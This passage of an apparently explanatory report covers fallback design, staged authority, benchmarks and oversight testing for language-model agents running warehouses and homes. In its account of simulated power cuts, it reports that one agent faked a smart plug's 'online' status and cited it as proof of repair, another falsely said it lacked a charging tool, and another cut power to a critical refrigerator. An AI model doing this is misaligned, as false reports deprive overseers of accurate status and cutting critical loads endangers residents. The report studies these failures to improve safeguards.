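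A regular signal of this kind is called a heartbeat. *Heartbeat Signal*, from the documentation of the open-source building-control platform VOLTTRON, describes software that switches a value on the device between 0 and 1. If the switching stops, the device should ideally resume normal operation. But this heartbeat shows only that the platform is running, and it could continue while a language model on the same computer is stuck. The agent's software should therefore send the heartbeat only after a complete cycle, with fresh readings and a finished decision.

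A longer timer causes fewer false trips but delays the fallback. Suppose the warehouse agent sends a heartbeat every five minutes and the network loses one message in 100 at random (illustrative figures). The agent sends about 105,000 messages a year, so a timer that reacts to a single missed message would trip falsely about 1,050 times a year. The chance of losing three given messages in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million, so a timer that waits for three misses would trip falsely about once in ten years. Real losses come in clusters, so false trips would be more frequent than this. Waiting for three misses also delays the fallback by 15 minutes, which is harmless in the fish store but far too long for a reactor that has lost its cooling.

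The warehouse also needs a rule for when the agent gets control back. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a long Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025, during which automatic health checks alternated between failing and passing even though the machines behind them were healthy. The software kept taking working machines out of service and putting them back until engineers switched off the automatic removal. On a poor connection, the warehouse could likewise switch between two setpoints every few minutes and wear out its compressors. It would be reasonable to require an hour of steady contact before the agent gets control back.

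### Local control that still needed the cloud

After the watchdog trips, ordinary local control has to work without the failed service. This can be hard to verify. In August 2026, the cloud service for Petlibro's pet feeders failed for about a day and a half. The feeders stored their schedules locally and should have kept following them, but TechSpot's *Petlibro outage left some smart feeders offline and pets missing scheduled meals* (2026) reported that many owners found they had not. Several owners were away from home and couldn't check whether their pets had eaten.

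Petlibro later explained that some models had the schedule, but their clocks drifted without the cloud, and power interruptions added further delays. Other models relied on the cloud more heavily to keep time. A feeding marked "Unknown" in the app might still have happened, so according to the company, owners could confirm a meal during the outage only by looking in the bowl or using a camera that did not depend on Petlibro's cloud.

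When Petlibro first restarted the service, so many feeders reconnected at once that the service failed again, and engineers had to bring it back in stages. Some feeders stayed offline until their owners reset them by hand. On one model, the reset erased the feeding schedule.

Petlibro's account does not involve a language model, but a home agent that keeps its heating schedule on a remote server would have the same weakness. Unplugging the router for ten minutes would not reveal a drifting clock, so a much better test would be a weekend without a connection, with a power cut in the middle.

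### Why no single fallback is safe everywhere

Engineers often choose between holding the last setting and switching the equipment off. A system with no plan usually does nothing about a new fault. Each of these can cause harm in all three cases:

| Response | House | Refrigerated warehouse | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setting | The heating stays off as a frost begins, and a pipe bursts | A defrost heater stays on and warms the fish | The reactor stays at 82 °C while its cooling water gets warmer |
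| Switch off | The heat pump stops on a freezing night | The compressors stop and the fish thaw | The cooling pump stops while the reaction still gives off heat |
| Do nothing | A leaking pipe floods the kitchen | The vaccines warm up after their compressor fails | Feed keeps flowing after the cooling fails |

Holding the last setting after a failure avoids sudden changes, but that setting can become unsuitable. During the AWS outage, some owners of Eight Sleep's connected beds found the heat stuck on full, and others found the bed stuck in a sitting position, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*. A setting that suits someone at bedtime may be unbearable at three in the morning, when all they can do is unplug the bed.

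Each of the three responses suits some situations. A lamp over the stairs should stay on, and a car charger can usually switch off. If the agent loses contact while the house is already under thermostat control at 20 °C, nothing needs to change. The action list should therefore give each action's fallback beside it.

"Off" also needs a definition for each device. At the plant, shutting down the reactor safely means closing the feed while the stirrer and cooling water keep running. The interlock should carry out this sequence, because cutting the building's power would not.

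### Commands that expire and are safe to repeat

A faulty network can deliver a command late, twice or not at all. Many home devices use the messaging standard MQTT. According to the standards body OASIS, MQTT's "at least once" delivery setting gets messages through but can produce duplicates. If the agent sends "lower the setpoint by 3 °C" and the message arrives twice, the fish store's setpoint goes from −22 °C to −28 °C instead of −25 °C. The command "set the setpoint to −25 °C" is idempotent, meaning that a duplicate changes nothing.

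Some actions can't take this form. Starting a defrost or dispensing a meal twice is different from doing it once. Each of these commands needs its own number, and the device should ignore any command whose number it has already handled. It also has to store those numbers through a restart, because duplicates are most likely around a power cut.

Commands that could arrive late need an expiry time. A post on OASIS's discussion list quotes a rule from version 5.0 of the standard that the server must delete its copy of a message if the message expires before the server starts delivering it. This prevents the server from delivering a command that has waited too long, but it doesn't prevent a device from receiving a command on time and acting on it late.

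The AWS outage began with a delay of that kind. Before updating the internet addresses of a database service, a program checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but it then ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, a second copy of the program applied a newer plan. The slow copy did not repeat its check and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan, which left the service without any addresses. According to AWS, the automation could not repair this, and people had to step in.

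The check was correct when the program made it but later went out of date, as a person's approval can. A device should therefore compare the expiry time with a reliable clock immediately before it acts.

An expiry time can also end a setting that is already in force. The warehouse agent could send a single command that means "−25 °C until five o'clock, then −22 °C". If the agent fails at three, the local controller still restores the standard −22 °C setpoint at five, because it doesn't need a second command from the agent. The end state needs more thought when a command responds to a fault. For example, a valve closed to stop a leak should stay closed until somebody has found the leak.

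### Confirming the result with an independent sensor

A device's acknowledgement may mean only that the message arrived. The device's status report is better evidence, but a valve can report "closed" while grit holds it open. A flow meter on the pipe shows whether water is still flowing. If it still reads 10 litres a minute after the kitchen valve reports closed, the software should close the main valve.

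The confirming sensor has to measure the condition that determines whether the equipment is safe. In 2017, floodwater cut off cooling at a chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, that stored organic peroxides, which can catch fire if they get too warm. Workers moved the peroxides into refrigerated trailers. According to *Extreme Weather, Extreme Consequences*, from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, only some trailers transmitted temperatures, and those readings were of the air, not the peroxides. Emergency responders used this incomplete data when they decided to reopen a highway beside the plant, and police officers then drove through smoke.

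In the warehouse, a probe inside a pallet would show what the air sensor misses.

If two temperature sensors disagree, the software often can't tell which is wrong. In a store of frozen fish, it can act on the warmer reading and accept a higher electricity bill. But some vaccines are ruined by freezing as well as by warmth, so if one sensor shows 1 °C and the other 9 °C, either more or less cooling could destroy them. A room that stores these vaccines therefore needs three sensors, so that the controller can use the middle reading and ignore a sensor that has failed.

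### How agents handled 810 simulated power cuts

The fallbacks described so far assume that the agent has stopped working. An agent that is still running might do better than a fixed fallback, because it can work out which devices have failed and repair them. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested this in November with nine language models, using agents that controlled a live Home Assistant system with simulated devices and more than 90 software tools.

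Each run covered a power cut from beginning to end. The agent had four hours' warning, one hour's warning or none. Before the cut, it could charge an electric car, which then served as the house's battery. During the cut, it had to keep critical devices running, such as a refrigerator or a breathing machine for sleep apnoea, while leaving enough charge for someone to drive away in an emergency. When power returned, some devices were randomly off, unreachable or at the wrong setpoint. The agent had to restore them, critical ones first, within ten minutes and 30 steps.

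The researchers tested every model on 15 random variations of each warning period with two prompts (written instructions for the task), for a total of 15 × 3 × 9 × 2 = 810 runs. They wrote one prompt themselves and produced the other with GEPA, an automatic method that rewrote the prompt using practice homes. All the final tests took place in a single simulated house.

In this table, the figure for the original prompt comes before the one for the optimised prompt:

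| Model | Faults repaired | Critical demand met | Battery left |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 96% / 94% | 93% / 77% | 15% / 20% |
| qwen3.8-27b | 94% / 94% | 84% / 62% | 20% / 28% |
| gemma-4-31b | 82% / 85% | 96% / 88% | 8% / 18% |
| gpt-5-mini | 81% / 89% | 96% / 85% | 16% / 20% |
| gemma-4-26b-a4b | 76% / 72% | 93% / 94% | 9% / 14% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56% / 29% | 95% / 87% | 7% / 15% |
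| gpt-oss-20b | 37% / 4% | 92% / 94% | 7% / 7% |
| mistral-small-3.2-24b | 30% / 23% | 93% / 91% | 7% / 8% |
| gpt-5-nano | 20% / 13% | 93% / 89% | 6% / 8% |

With the original prompt, the best model repaired 96% of the faults and the worst repaired 20%. With the optimised prompt, gpt-oss-20b repaired an average of 4%, and none in the runs that had no warning.

Many agents did little in response to the disaster warning. With the original prompt, six of the nine models added an average of only 20 percentage points of charge in four hours. In one run, charging at the default rate alone raised the battery from 28% to 49%, while a faster rate could have raised it to 69%. One agent wrote a report recommending that somebody charge the car and wrongly claimed that it had no tool to do so. Another treated the alert as a software fault and began a bug report.

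Some agents did active harm. In a run with four hours' warning, gpt-oss-20b treated the refrigerator as a "non-critical" load and cut its power, even though the system had labelled it critical. A validator with one rule against switching off critical devices would have blocked that command.

In another run, a smart plug for a television did not reconnect after the power cut. The gpt-5-mini agent sent an MQTT message that marked the plug as "online", and later used that status as proof of the repair, although the plug was still dead. This hardly matters for a television, but a false status for a medical device could stop anyone from looking for the fault. A test that reads the same status page could also wrongly pass. The designer should let only the device write its own status, and confirm important repairs in another way, such as by measuring the current the device draws.

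#### What the optimised prompt traded away

With the optimised prompt, most models left more charge in the battery, but six of them clearly met less of the critical demand. The trade-off was worst for qwen3.8-27b when it had no warning. The battery's remaining charge rose from 7% to 16%, while the share of critical demand met fell from 75% to 47%.

Keeping charge in reserve leaves less of the battery for running devices now. Saving charge may be right if a wildfire is approaching and the family will need the car, but it is wrong if a resident needs that charge to run a breathing machine tonight. Because a prompt optimiser has no information about a particular family's needs, the household should set the reserve and name the devices that must stay on, and fixed code should enforce both.

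The longer prompt also caused a new mistake. It included a sensible rule against charging the car while the car is powering the house. One deepseek-v4.1-flash agent kept following the rule after mains power returned and left the car uncharged.

These were mostly smaller models, and the best models of late 2026 would probably repair more. But the strongest models run in data centres, and a house may lose its internet connection when the power fails. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez included open models partly because they can run locally. They estimate that qwen3.8-27b needs about 14 GB of memory, little enough to run on a home computer with a battery. The study did not compare the models with an ordinary program that saves every device's state before the cut and restores it afterwards. Such a program would handle most of the wrong setpoints, so it is unclear how much the language models added.

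#### Results on other failures

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026), an October paper by the same researchers, covers a wider range of faults. It has 50 failure cases in ten categories, including cloud outages, conflicting sensor readings, split networks and failed updates. The researchers tested six models on 25 of the cases and compared each model's commands with a reference answer. The F1 score, which penalises both missing and unnecessary commands, ranged from 33% to 49%. Some of these models scored close to 90% on ordinary requests involving several devices.

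A low score doesn't always mean a dangerous response, because a safe repair that differs from the reference answer also loses marks. The paper recommends using agents that work in repeated steps to handle failures, and models that answer once to handle ordinary commands. The evidence for using agents to handle failures is weak. grok-4-1 had the best result, rising from 47.0% with a single answer to 48.6% as an agent, with a margin of error of about ten points either way.

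In Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's trial, the agent needed a temporary access token for every tool, and an authorised user could cancel the token at any time. They also kept critical devices out of the trial. Cancelling a token stops new commands but doesn't undo the last one, so the equipment still needs its own fallback.

### A fallback plan for the refrigerated warehouse

A cold store may be in the most danger after the power returns. CSB's *Key Lessons for Preventing Hydraulic Shock in Industrial Refrigeration Systems* (2015) describes a 2010 accident at a warehouse in Theodore, Alabama. After a power cut of more than seven hours, an operator cleared an alarm while troubleshooting the system. This reset a freezer in the middle of a defrost, when hot ammonia gas fills its cooling coils. The control software switched to cooling without first releasing the gas. The hot gas met cold liquid,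 and the pressure shock burst a pipe on the roof.

About 14.6 tonnes of ammonia escaped, and 32 people went to hospital. Staff tried to close off the leak with the rest of the system running because they didn't want to stop refrigeration for the whole site. The CSB found that the emergency stop would have made the release much smaller. An agent with a tool for clearing alarms could repeat the operator's mistake in a second, so the warehouse agent should not have that tool.

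Backups also need to survive the event that makes them necessary. In Crosby, the same flood disabled the mains supply, the generators, the liquid-nitrogen cooling and the refrigerated trailers. The warehouse's spare refrigerator helps if one compressor fails, but a power cut would shut it down too, so the plan also needs insulated boxes with cool packs.

With those lessons, and assuming that the warehouse uses ammonia, its plan could look like this. All the figures are illustrative.

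| Trigger | What happens without the agent | When the agent may act again |
|---|---|---|
| No completed agent cycle for 15 minutes | The local controller sets the fish store to −22 °C and the vaccine room to 3 °C | After an hour of steady contact |
| Air sensors in the fish store differ by more than 2 °C | The controller uses the warmer reading and blocks idle periods | After a technician has checked both sensors |
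| No confirmation of a setpoint within a minute | The software resends the same numbered command twice, then leaves the controller at −22 °C | After a test command succeeds |
| A compressor draws no current 30 seconds after a start command | For the fish store, the controller starts another compressor. For the vaccine room, it alerts the manager and follows the escalation ladder | After the repair |
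| Mains power fails | A generator supplies the vaccine room, the controller and the alarms | After the restart and the manager's approval |
| Ammonia sensors detect a leak | An interlock stops the compressors and pumps, closes the valves and sounds the evacuation alarm | After an engineer has restarted the system |

If the mains power fails at 01:00, a battery keeps the controller, the sensors and a mobile modem running. The generator should start within a minute. If it doesn't, the fish will keep for many hours with the doors shut, but the vaccine room would reach its limit at 02:00.

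If the generator has not started by 01:05, the controller sounds a siren in the guard's office. Packing the vaccines takes 25 minutes, so the guard must begin by 01:35. The phone network may also be down, so the instructions are on a card beside the boxes, and the guard can follow them without reaching the manager.

When power returns at 04:00, the controller treats every coil that was defrosting at 01:00 as still full of hot gas, and releases the pressure before opening the valve for cooling. It then starts the compressors two minutes apart to avoid overloading the supply. VOLTTRON's *Platform Driver* has a similar option for buildings that staggers the return of many devices to their default settings.

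The agent comes back online at 04:10 in read-only mode. The commands it issued before the cut have expired, including a plan to let the fish store warm slightly during the expensive morning hours. At 07:00, the air is back at −22 °C, but a probe in the pallet nearest the door still reads −17 °C. The manager keeps the agent in read-only mode and leaves the compressors running until the probe reads below −20 °C.

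## Testing before the agent gets more authority

Before a warehouse manager lets the agent change setpoints while she sleeps, she needs evidence that the agent and the fallbacks work at her site and that the people on call respond when needed. The usual way to get it is to give the agent authority in stages, moving to the next stage only when test results from the current one justify it.

### Seven stages of authority

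Vyas and Mercangöz expect plant agents to start as non-critical advisers that suggest fixes or point out odd conditions, and to get direct control later. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a framework for machines that process long sheets of material, in which every change the model proposes must pass a simulation before it reaches the machine. CISA and its partners suggest using test equipment before production systems where possible.

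Combining this with the positions a person can take gives seven stages. The table applies them to one action, lowering the fish store's setpoint at noon. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent can do | Reason to enter | Reason to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Control a computer model of the warehouse | Engineers have graded the action and written its limits | The model stops matching the site's records |
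| Test hardware | Control an empty cold room | 300 varied simulated runs cross no limit | The room responds in a way the simulation did not predict |
| Silent operation | Read live data and log proposals, with no means of sending them | The watchdog, stop button and fallback work in the empty room | More than 1% of cycles lack a reading |
| Advice only | Show proposals that the manager enters by hand | Engineers find no dangerous proposal in a log that includes hot weather and a compressor fault | One dangerous proposal, or corrections to more than one in 20 |
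| Action with approval | Act once the manager agrees | Results match the predictions, and she catches nine in ten planted errors | Her catch rate falls below 80% |
| Action under watch | Act while she watches and can stop it | 300 approved actions, none of which she had to reverse, and a successful takeover drill | A failed drill, or nobody at the screen |
| Unsupervised operation | Carry out this one action alone | A full season under watch, and a worst case that the owner accepts | The agent reaches its daily limit, a sensor fails or the model changes |

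Software should automatically withdraw the agent's authority when it can measure the condition that justifies doing so, and should switch the equipment to its fallback mode. A person should decide when to restore that authority.

Each action goes through the stages separately, so one agent can be at several stages at once. The agent may eventually lower the setpoint unsupervised while still needing approval to raise it to −12 °C. The command that changes the alarm limit should never enter the sequence, because the agent doesn't need it.

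Silent operation takes little effort and finds many problems. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, calls it "shadow mode" and ranks it as the most important discipline in its 90-day plan for office processes. Shadow mode exposes missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless escalations and corrections that employees had been making without anyone noticing. In a warehouse, 90 days could pass without a hot spell, so silent operation should last until the log contains the conditions that matter.

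A test in which the agent only proposes settings also can't show what those settings would have done. If the agent proposes −25 °C and the controller stays at −22 °C, engineers can judge the first proposal, but not how the agent would have handled its consequences.

### How Google's cooling system got direct control

Google gave an AI system authority over data-centre cooling in stages. The system used neural networks that predicted energy use from sensor readings, rather than a language model. In 2016, Google reported that the system had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. At that stage it only made recommendations, which operators checked and carried out.

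According to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the operators said that this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could get similar savings without them. By August 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the results of many combinations of actions, and chose the one that would use least energy within the safety limits. Eight safeguards surrounded it:

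- The software discarded actions that it was not confident about.
- It checked each action against the operators' limits, and the local control system then checked it against its own.
- It monitored the plant continuously for broken limits.
- If the system broke one, control passed automatically to a neutral state.
- The transfer was gradual, to avoid sudden changes.
- The cloud software and the site stayed in constant communication.
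- Conventional rules stood ready as a backup.
- Operators could take over at any time.

Google also accepted smaller savings by keeping the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used. Savings compared with past performance were 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao describe the system as safe and dependable but don't report the number of overrides or failovers, which another site would most need to know. The operators' complaint about effort was a good reason to want the next stage but didn't show that the system was ready for it.

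The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners of the corporate world?* (2022) reported that the algorithms were still adjusting Google's data centres, that Google had begun to offer a similar service to cloud customers, and that former employees had founded a company, Phaidra, to sell this kind of control to industry.

Better evidence on savings comes from *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which describes three-month trials of a related system at two other sites, a university and a mixed-use commercial building. The new system and the existing control program ran on alternate days. The researchers excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports savings of 9% at the university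 and 13% at the commercial building, and points out that two field experiments are not a broad, lasting rollout.

These savings are much smaller than Google's, but the old program was a strong baseline because engineers had tuned it before the trial. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve.

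The building managers in those trials could easily recognise a situation that broke a limit, but found it very hard to list all the limits beforehand, a difficulty that applies to any agent. The final list had 59 limits on actions and 24 on readings, and some were so tight that the old program broke them as well. A good time to discover such unwritten limits is while the agent is running silently or only giving advice, because a bad proposal then does no harm.

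Second, past records were a poor test. The old program had nearly always chosen the same settings, so a model could predict the records well without accounting for the effect of its own actions. Luo and colleagues found this by changing one setting at a time, for example moving a chiller's temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as an engineer would expect. The same check works on a language model. Even if the agent's log looks good, the agent isn't ready for the next stage if its forecast for the fish is identical at −22 °C and −25 °C.

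### What household benchmarks show

For home agents, researchers have already built simulations that anyone can use to compare models. *SMH-Bench* (June 2026) has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. Thirteen models attempted the tasks both by answering at once from a summary of the home and by looking up devices and sending commands through tools. A model passes a control task only if the right devices change and all the others stay as they were.

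Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average, 85.2% with tools.

| Type of task | Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools | Best score of any model, either way |
|---|---|---|
| Simple control | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Several devices or conditions | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Unclear requests | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Automation rules | 64.0% | 70.7% |
| Conversations with several turns | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Remembered preferences | 86.0% | 88.0% |
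| Questions about the home | 88.0% | 95.0% |

Letting models inspect the home helped most with unclear requests, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 61.3% to 91.3%. It did not reliably help with automation rules, where GPT-5.4 fell from 65.3% to 49.3%. Models also did worse in larger homes. The paper reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools fell from 95.3% in simple homes to 83.8% in complex ones. Both figures are above that model's overall average of 83.5%, so they probably cover only some of the tasks.

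*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 600 tasks, half of them impossible, such as a request to control a device the room doesn't have. Its simulator changes temperature, humidity, light and air quality over time and can fast-forward to check whether a scheduled command worked. GPT-5.1 had the highest score in nine of the 12 categories.

| Type of task | Best score, possible requests | Best score, impossible requests |
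|---|---|---|
| Questions about the home | 100% | 94% |
| Unstated needs ("it feels sticky") | 80% | 56% |
| Direct commands | 88% | 92% |
| Scheduling at a set time | 60% | 100% |
| Scheduling after another device finishes | 72% | 92% |
| Making two devices finish together | 56% | 50% |

Newer models have come out since both tests and would probably score higher. HomeBench, a 2025 benchmark, is even older, so its early scores are out of date. It compared models' commands with reference answers and did not simulate a changing home.

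Agents did poorly at scheduling in both benchmarks. Scheduling matters more for oversight than its share of the tasks suggests, because scheduled commands often run when nobody is there. In SimuHome, as on many real platforms, the scheduler confirms only that it has stored the command. If the command fails later, the agent receives no error.

In more than 40% of the successful direct commands, the agent's first attempt was invalid and it corrected itself after an error message. When Seo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 review its own schedules, it repaired at most 18.5% of the failures that involved waiting for another device, and none of those that involved devices finishing together. When the system immediately reported that a scheduled command had failed, the model repaired 55% to 67%. Seo and colleagues call that an upper bound because a real home has no perfect failure detector, but checking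 the device at the scheduled time could still catch some failures.

The most common errors are not the most dangerous. In SMH-Bench's analysis of DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest group was missing or badly formed output, which a validator can reject. Without tools, the model also often acted when it should have asked, or sent invalid commands. GPT-4.1's errors in SimuHome were worse for a resident. For example, when asked to warm a kitchen that had no heat pump, it ran the one in the living room. When a request could be fulfilled but the user's need was unstated, 71% of its errors involved a wrong device, a wrong command or a skipped step. On scheduling requests, those mistakes made up 40% of errors, and miscalculated times made up another 25%.

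GPT-5.1 got better results but took longer, averaging more than 100 seconds for most types of scheduling. That delay is acceptable for scheduling the next day's laundry, but too long for responding to a leaking pipe.

### What the scores leave out about rare hazards

In these scores, a lamp left on counts as much as a door left unlocked. A model that scores 95% on simple control might make all its mistakes on lamps or all of them on locks. A designer should therefore count the failures for each grade of action before looking at any average.

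Rare hazards cause another problem, which appears in *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models notice them. *SmartBench* gave models 4,400 real and generated records from homes, each either a snapshot or a sequence of events. Half contained a planted anomaly, such as a lock left open while everyone was away or a humidifier running while the air got drier.

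On snapshots, GPT-5 found 68.9% of the anomalies and raised a false alarm on 5.5% of the normal records. Its alarms were right 92.6% of the time, but about half the test records were anomalies, and hazards are much rarer in real homes. Suppose that one snapshot in 1,000 shows a real hazard. In 100,000 snapshots, the model would find about 69 of the 100 hazards and raise about 5,500 false alarms on the 99,900 normal records. Only about 1 alarm in 80 would be real, and a resident would soon stop reading them.

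On sequences, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 score, 67.6%. F1 combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are right. Half the records were anomalous, so a program that always raised an alarm would score 66.7%. Gemini came close to doing that, with false alarms on 78.2% of normal sequences. Examples in the prompt improved most models, and newer models may do much better. Until someone demonstrates that improvement at realistic anomaly rates, the leak sensor and the smoke alarm should keep their own fixed triggers.

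### How many trials are enough

If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, completing all *n* trials without a failure is good evidence that the agent's failure rate is lower than *p*.

With Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort, Alhazmi's simulated plant survived all 39 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7.4% at 95% confidence, calculated as 1 − 0.05^(1/39). Dividing 3 by the number of episodes gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

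| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

The benchmarks are small by this standard. Each category in SimuHome has 50 tasks, so even a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 5.8%.

Repeated runs of the same scenario provide less evidence than the same number of runs of different scenarios. The 39 episodes covered 13 scenarios, with three runs of each. If all three runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 13 independent trials, and the limit would be about 21%. The right figure is between 7.4% and 21%. That range applies only to the kinds of fault that Alhazmi chose, which are not a random sample of the faults in a working plant.

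Live operation has the same weakness. A warehouse agent that decides once an hour makes 3,000 decisions in 125 days, but the ones it makes on a mild afternoon are nearly identical. If 3% of the decisions are exceptions, such as a failed sensor, the log contains 90 exceptions. Even if the agent handles all 90 correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 3.3% on exceptions, the cases where it is most likely to fail.

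Test runs are better used on new combinations of fault, weather, load and time of day than on a tenth repeat of the same fault. A few repeats are still useful because they show whether the agent gives the same answer twice. A site will probably never collect enough varied trials for the most severe harms, which is another reason to rely on an interlock or withhold the command from the agent.

### Testing the people who supervise

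Testing the agent does not show whether the manager would notice its mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for banks, describes how to measure this, and most of its method also applies to equipment. Its rating of an approval arrangement depends on what reviewers do. If the log shows that they accept everything by reflex, the agent goes in the next higher class of autonomy, whatever its settings. In the warehouse, if the manager approves an action in two seconds every time, that action is in practice at a later stage than testing has justified, and it should go back to advice only.

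The main test is a harmless planted error. The software sends the manager a plainly wrong proposal, such as a defrost while the loading door is open, and blocks it whatever she answers. These tests measure how often she catches errors. The false details should appear only in the request, never on the live displays, where someone might act on them. She should know that such tests happen, and the software should tell her the result immediately.

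Small samples are a problem here too. If a manager stops 18 of 20 planted errors, her measured rate is 90%, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. To show that it is above 90%, she would have to catch 29 in a row. If she gets only two real requests a month, adding 29 false ones would change how she reads them, because she would expect most requests to be fake. The owner could pool results from several managers, or plant most of the errors in a training session and only a few in live work. The training session will probably overstate the catch rate, because people know they are being tested.

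For takeovers, Hsu and colleagues recommend measuring whether the agent asked for help at the right moment, how long the person took to acknowledge the request and to reach competent control, what information she received, and what the agent did in the meantime. A person can acknowledge a request long before she reaches competent control. In an illustrative drill, the vaccine room's compressor has a simulated failure at 02:10, and the manager's phone rings at 02:17. She acknowledges at 02:21, opens the control page at 02:27, first picks the wrong compressor, and gives the right command at 02:36. She took four minutes to acknowledge and 19 to reach competent control, and the response-time test should use the 19-minute figure.

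Drills should include cases where the agent is wrong or absent. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, including their own senses and separate temperature or vibration readings, and to know what to do if the output is invalid. For the warehouse, that means one drill in which the agent reports that a silent compressor is healthy, and another in which the manager runs the site for a night without the agent. The daily switching in Luo and colleagues' trials had a similar benefit because it kept the old control program in regular use.

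### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to the system as it was that day. Hsu and colleagues attach it to the whole installation, meaning the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, surroundings and responsible owner. They ask for a written list that separates changes that cancel the result from changes that need a partial retest and changes that don't matter. An illustrative list for the warehouse might be:

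| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | All simulated runs, then silent operation before any authority returns |
| Edited prompt | All simulated runs, including those the edit should not affect |
| New tool or wider range | The grading of the action, then every stage from simulation |
| New compressor or moved sensor | The match between simulation and site, then silent operation |
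| New manager or approval screen | Planted errors and a takeover drill |
| New layout for the monthly report | Nothing |

Prompt edits need the full set of tests because their side effects are hard to foresee. In the simulated power cuts described earlier, an optimised prompt saved more battery charge but left more of the critical devices without power.

Comparing average scores before and after an update can hide new faults. If the old model gets 291 of 300 recorded cases right and the new one gets 292, the new model may have fixed seven mistakes and introduced six, one of which is relying on a thermometer stuck at one reading. Engineers should read every case in which the two models differ and weigh it by the grade of the action.

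The owner also has to find out when something changes. CISA and its partners advise owners to negotiate contracts that spell out a product's AI features, and to keep control over when those features are on. A contract can also fix the model version and require the supplier to give notice before replacing it. Every night, the software can run 50 recorded cases and raise an alert if the decisions shift by more than they normally vary. Hsu and colleagues mention the stricter option of letting a test result expire after a set number of days unless someone renews it with new evidence.

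Equipment can change even when nobody modifies it. In the cooling trials, temperature sensors drifted over time, then jumped when technicians recalibrated them. Chillers lose efficiency over months and years as dirt and scale build up, and recover as soon as they are cleaned. A warehouse agent that passed its tests in April may be controlling compressors that behave differently by October. The software can keep comparing each predicted temperature with the measured one, and return the agent to an advisory role if the gap grows beyond what the tests allowed.

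## What is lost and gained when the person is removed

Suppose the warehouse agent has passed every test for one action, and the owner wants to stop asking the manager about it. Planted errors can show how many mistakes she would have caught, but not the other benefits of involving her, such as her noticing a worn door or remembering how to run the compressors herself.

### What the person was contributing

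The times in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Contribution | Can a machine check replace it? | How its loss would show | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that no sensor carries | Partly, one known fact at a time | The agent makes a choice that anyone on site could see is wrong | Days to weeks |
| Physical inspection | Partly, with cameras, gas detectors and vibration sensors | Bigger repair bills, because nobody saw the fault early | Months |
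| Errors unlike the model's own | Partly, with rules, simulations and independent sensors | The same mistake happens again and again | A season or more |
| Noticing that the goal is wrong | Hardly | Good figures and unhappy customers | Months |
| Consent of the people affected | No, though software can record and enforce it | Complaints, plug-in heaters, disconnected devices | Days, or never if people don't know about the agent |
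| Accountability | No, though logs help | Nobody can explain a loss or change the rule behind it | At the first serious incident |
| Running the equipment by hand | Only where an automatic fallback covers the fault | A slow or clumsy takeover | In a drill, or at the first long failure |

Engineers can turn some of the manager's knowledge into data. The agent can learn about the four o'clock truck from the delivery calendar, and a vibration sensor may pick up the compressor that has sounded wrong since Tuesday. But engineers can add only what somebody thought of in advance, and the manager is most useful when something unexpected happens. Few people may have this knowledge. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of industrial security practitioners in which 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create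 severe operational risk. The best time to record what the manager knows is while she is still correcting the agent's proposals, because she can be asked the reason for each correction.

A person who approves the agent's requests while standing in the cold store might also smell ammonia, see ice on the floor or feel a draught from a worn door seal. If she has always approved requests by phone from home, ending the requests loses none of these observations.

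A reviewer is most valuable if she makes different mistakes from the agent. Suppose the agent makes 20 mistakes a year and the manager misses 40% of the mistakes she reviews. If her misses are unrelated to whatever misled the agent, about eight get through. If a thermometer stuck at −22 °C misleads them both, all 20 may get through. People also notice things that tools might miss. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that human operators in the same survey noticed 20% of the reported security incidents, compared with 38% for dedicated detection systems. These figures don't show whether the tools would later have found the incidents that operators noticed.

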